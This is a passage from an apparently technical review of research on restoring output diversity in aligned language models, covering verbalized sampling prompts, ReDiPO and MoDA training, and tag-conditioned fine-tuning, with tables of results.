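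1. Ask for several answers and a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee."
2. Have a program separate the answers from the numbers. The wording in *Gacha Decoding* makes this easier by requesting a structured format with one field for the text and one for the probability.
3. Keep all the answers, or draw one of them, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
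4. Repeat in a fresh conversation until there are enough answers.

The researchers collected 30 answers per request with each method, either one at a time or in six lists of five. They used ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows the average embedding distance as a percentage, followed by people's ratings of pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

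| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests, measured by embedding distance. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produces 59% to 89% of that gain. Human readers, however, found stories hardly more diverse with the plain list, but more diverse with the version that includes probabilities. For jokes, they agreed that nearly all of the gain comes from the list.

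The distance scores may also overstate how many ideas the lists contain. If a model wrote the same five unrelated jokes in all six calls, only 75 of the 435 pairs would match, so the average distance would be 83%, even though removing duplicates would leave only five of the 30 jokes.

The added variety came with somewhat lower quality. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, lists with probabilities scored 4.3 points below direct answers for the smaller models and 2.7 below for the larger ones. Plain lists scored 2.2 and 1.1 points below direct answers, respectively. Having the model reason before it wrote the list nearly eliminated the loss and increased diversity further.

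*Verbalized Sampling* also reports recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This could be a share of the base model's total diversity or of the diversity that post-training removed, but about a third is still missing in either case.

A more practical test used the method to write training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions with each method, and Qwen3-32B supplied the solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned three smaller Qwen models on each set. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the three models and three maths benchmarks.

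| Method of writing questions | GPT-4.1's questions | Gemini's questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| One at a time | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| Plain list | 34.5 | 34.1 |
| List with probabilities | 37.3 | 34.9 |

Questions written one at a time made the models worse on average, and lists made them better. Including the probabilities added nearly three points with GPT-4.1 but less than one with Gemini.

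### What the stated probabilities add

The paper's theoretical argument for having the model state probabilities assumes total collapse, meaning the model returns the same list every time. Drawing from a plain list then gives every item an equal chance, whereas drawing according to stated probabilities could reproduce the base model's distribution. The proof shows only that a reply could contain the right probability for every possible answer, not that a model can estimate those probabilities. A list of five jokes also can't include every joke a base model might tell.

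The argument is also more about accuracy than variety, since drawing the storyteller's four topics equally often would give more variety than drawing them in their original proportions. In the creative-writing comparison, the scores appear to cover all 30 answers, so the stated probabilities would not affect them. Any advantage over a plain list would then have to come from how asking for probabilities changes what the model writes.

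Mentioning probabilities in a prompt might increase diversity simply by hinting that unusual answers are welcome. When researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for answers with a probability below some threshold, diversity rose as they lowered the threshold towards 0.001. This gives users a way to adjust diversity, and it would work even if the probabilities were meaningless.

The stated probabilities appear to be poor estimates. In the paper's example, the list of coffee jokes omits the police-report joke that the model repeatedly gives when asked directly, and assigns a probability of 0.18 to one about "latte love". The probabilities are supposed to reflect the base model's tendencies rather than the assistant's, but outsiders can't check them against a commercial assistant's base model because they don't have access to it. Lingo and Chhajer found almost no relation between such scores and how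 far an idea was from the average idea. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities diverged from their choices.

Independent tests from 2026 support asking for many answers at once more clearly than they support asking for probabilities. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five target distributions and measured total variation, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Eight prompts that requested a single answer per call had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52, even when they included an explanation of the problem or a sampling algorithm. Requests for a list of examples and for a list of probabilities each had an error of 0.03. However, the prompt had already stated the target, so describing it mostly meant repeating it.

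Their survey test was harder, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. For 100 questions from American opinion polls, simulating respondents one at a time gave an error of 0.46. Asking once for the whole population's distribution reduced the error to 0.22, about the same as verbalized sampling. This shows that the model has information about opinions that its one-at-a-time answers don't reflect. But it may have learned some of these percentages from published polls, so the result doesn't establish that it can report its own probabilities.

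In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), plain lists did well on questions with many correct answers. With up to 50 answers, an ordinary request for all the answers covered 88.6% of the possibilities for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 89.8% for GPT-4o. When the prompt also asked for probabilities, coverage was 89.8% for Llama and 84.3% for GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt reached only 79.2% and 68.6%. Coverage doesn't measure whether the answers come in the right proportions, which is where probabilities should help most.

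*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found almost no spread across 300 separate requests for travel destinations, at a temperature of either 0.2 or 1. Stated distributions were much wider, with the top five destinations receiving 58% and 46% of the probability. The study used the stated distributions as its reference, so it did not test whether they were accurate.

Researchers sometimes need a separate answer from each simulated person rather than a description of the population. To get these answers, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the question for each person, which cut the error by 21%. Each prompt still produced a nearly fixed answer, but the answer varied with the wording. SimpleStrat, a method in the thesis *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, has the model divide the possible answers into groups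 and then samples across the groups. In both cases the randomness comes from outside the model's choice of answer.

### Preference pairs that reward difference

Changes to training can test causes that changes to prompts cannot. If DPO reduces a model's diversity because of which answers are preferred in the training pairs, then training on pairs that prefer the less usual answer should increase it again. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) built such pairs with a method called ReDiPO.

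For each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts, they drew 16 answers from the assistant and 16 from its base model. The assistant rewrote the base model's answers in its own style while keeping the subject. Filters then removed unsafe answers and those that a reward model scored well below the assistant's average. The diversity of each remaining answer is

D(r) = 1 − the highest cosine similarity between r and any other answer

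The researchers paired answers with similar reward scores and marked the answer with the higher D in each pair as preferred. They kept the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in D and trained the assistant on them with ordinary DPO. Without the rewriting and the matched scores, the assistant could learn to prefer the base model's faults along with its ideas.

The table shows the number of distinct answers per set on NoveltyBench. For comparison, it includes DivPO, which here counted less probable answers as more diverse.

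| Model | Base | Assistant | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the diversity gap with the base model. Quality mostly held up, though Qwen's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10 and Llama's rate of following checkable instructions fell from 74% to 68%. OLMo improved slightly on both measures. All three models complied with fewer harmful requests than before. DDPO, which gives diverse winning responses more weight in training, made Qwen more varied than ReDiPO did in a separate comparison (6.83 against 5.88), but it raised Qwen's compliance with harmful requests to 30%, compared with 7.5% for ReDiPO.

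So DPO does not have to reduce a model's diversity. Training Llama with DPO on ordinary pairs lowered its diversity further, from 5.16 to 3.67, but training it on ReDiPO's pairs, which were chosen for difference, raised it. This fits explanations that attribute the collapse to preferences in the data, including typicality. It can't single out typicality, because such pairs would counteract a bias towards lists or harmless characters just as well. It also doesn't show that the assistant still had the missing ideas, because ReDiPO put them back into the training data. In ablations, the rewritten answers from the base model were one of the two main sources of the gain.

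### Numbered roles

MoDA, a method from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), changes the reward used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer alone, so a model gets no extra reward for giving a different good answer. If this causes the loss of diversity, a reward that depends on other answers to the same prompt should reverse it.

During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under system prompts that read "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to work out a division of labour. In outline, an answer's reward is

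quality + gate · distance to the nearest of the other five answers − penalties

with weights on the terms. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold comes from five answers that the original model gave to the same prompt, so that a strange but poor answer earns nothing for being strange. Using the nearest answer stops duplicates from hiding behind an outlier. Two identical answers both get zero for distance, however different the rest are. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

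MoDA raised the average embedding distance of Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, from 0.13 to 0.48 on held-out requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original 18. When the prompt doesn't include a role, the trained model answers like an ordinary assistant, and its average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 73.2%, up from 62.9% for the original. Most of that rise came from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model did far better with its reasoning on, so the rise may reflect better answer formatting as much as better knowledge.

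The ablations give the most direct evidence about causes. Prompting the untrained model with the roles helped much less than MoDA, whose embedding distance was 77% higher. Training with the roles but only a quality reward made answers less varied than prompting the untrained model with them. Training with only a diversity reward produced the most variety, but accuracy under the roles collapsed. Neither separate roles nor more reinforcement learning was enough without a diversity reward, and that reward had to be combined with a check on quality.

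With reasoning on, the distance reached 0.91, about what Jiang and colleagues measured between answers to entirely different requests. Although the embedding models differ, this suggests that the answers may barely share a subject. For the held-out requests, the researchers measured quality as accuracy on the general benchmarks without roles, which doesn't measure whether the varied answers were any good. On NoveltyBench, where they scored the varied answers directly, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with reasoning on. Another task, proposing a new research paper from earlier ones, gained almost no diversity with reasoning off (0.155 to 0.176).

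In the paper's example of a well-received book, a new pattern replaced the old one, which shows that this can happen. Six ordinary answers all named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Answers given under six roles named six different books, but three of the titles begin with "The Night" and a fourth is *The Midnight Library*. Embedding distance reflects the different plots and authors but not the similar titles, just as it did not reflect the emotional arcs that stayed uniform after diversity training.

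*PRISM* (2026), a newer method that shares its name with the dataset of contested questions, also trains a model to vary its answers on demand. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning for maths and code, where a model that keeps trying the same solution learns nothing new.

### Keeping the pretrained choice of subject

Springer and colleagues locate the problem in SFT. They separate what an answer is about, z, from how the model writes it:

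P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over possible subjects. Developers want SFT to improve Q, the writing. But if 90% of the example stories are about sea voyages, SFT also changes R, the choice of subject, from the base model's 40% to something near 90%. The explanation predicts that a model could learn the new Q and keep the old R.

The researchers had a model label passages of pretraining text with short tags for topic, setting, characters and similar features. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters to write the tags before each passage. During supervised fine-tuning, the models saw the tags of each example answer, but the tags did not count towards the training loss, with rare exceptions for formatting. The models therefore learned to write from tags without learning which tags were common in the examples. When a user makes a request, the model samples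 its own tags and then answers.

The main measure is the average entropy of eight labels for each story, such as its location and genre.

| Training | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| SFT with tags, no tags when answering | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method closed 85% of the gap between standard SFT and the base model at 2.5 billion parameters, and 73% and 56% at the smaller sizes. Benchmark accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of standard SFT, and the stories were more varied at the same judged quality. The models are very small by 2026 standards, and their stories can be odd, such as one that begins with a soaring crime rate and a "decline in the medical field".

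Adding tags only at the SFT stage gave little benefit, so the method requires pretraining a model from scratch, whereas developers can apply ReDiPO or MoDA to an existing base model.

A controlled experiment gives the clearest evidence about the cause. The researchers fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on about 200,000 examples from SimpleStories, restricting the topics to 5, 14 or 48. After standard SFT, the variety of the model's topics followed the variety of the data. With tags, the model's variety depended much less on the data, and when the researchers varied the stories' personas instead, it hardly depended on the data at all. Karouzos and colleagues had only observed that collapse varied along with the data, whereas this experiment changed the variety of the examples while keeping the algorithm and the amount of data the same.

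### Whether prompting can repair the loss

*Verbalized Sampling* concludes that aligned models retain much of their diversity and that prompts can bring it out, while Karouzos and colleagues conclude that collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies tested. The only inference-time remedy that Karouzos and colleagues tried was removing the reasoning from Think's replies. They sampled separate answers from small models using the same request each time, without asking for lists or probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* changed the request to ask for these, mostly used much larger models, and scored answers that a model had listed together.

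A model's weights define a different distribution for every prompt, so the same model can give nearly identical answers to "Tell me a joke" and a varied list in reply to "Tell me five jokes". The nearly identical answers support Karouzos and colleagues, and the varied list supports *Verbalized Sampling*.

Jang and colleagues provide direct evidence that the narrow default is in the weights. Keeping the prompt fixed, they added varying amounts of the difference between an assistant's weights and its base model's to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error in matching a target distribution was 0.20 with none of the difference, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 1.25 times as much. The models trained on tags show that one set of weights can produce both narrow and varied text, since the 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 8.30 when it wrote tags first and 7.01 when it didn't. However, its developers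 had trained it to use tags, so an ordinary assistant may be able to produce less variety.

Prompting does not fully restore diversity. Springer and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants of up to 72 billion parameters with their base models, prompting the assistants with direct requests, asking them to brainstorm before writing, or requesting several stories in one conversation. The last method helped most, but none made the assistants as diverse as the base models. Samuel and colleagues likewise found that asking an assistant for diverse answers produced much less diversity than ReDiPO.

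In Springer and colleagues' tests, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants wrote less varied ones. This may help explain why *Verbalized Sampling* found bigger gains in larger models, since they would have more unused variety to recover. Larger models are also better at following complicated prompts, so the gains alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The claim that nothing can be done at inference time is therefore too broad if it covers new prompts, and the claim that prompts restore a model's original diversity is too strong. *Verbalized Sampling* reports gains after SFT, RLHF and RLVR, but a direct test of the dispute would ask the model at every stage of Olmo 3 for plain lists and for lists with probabilities, using Karouzos and colleagues' tasks. It would need to count distinct good answers across separate calls, so that a list of five ideas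 repeated six times would count as five ideas rather than thirty.
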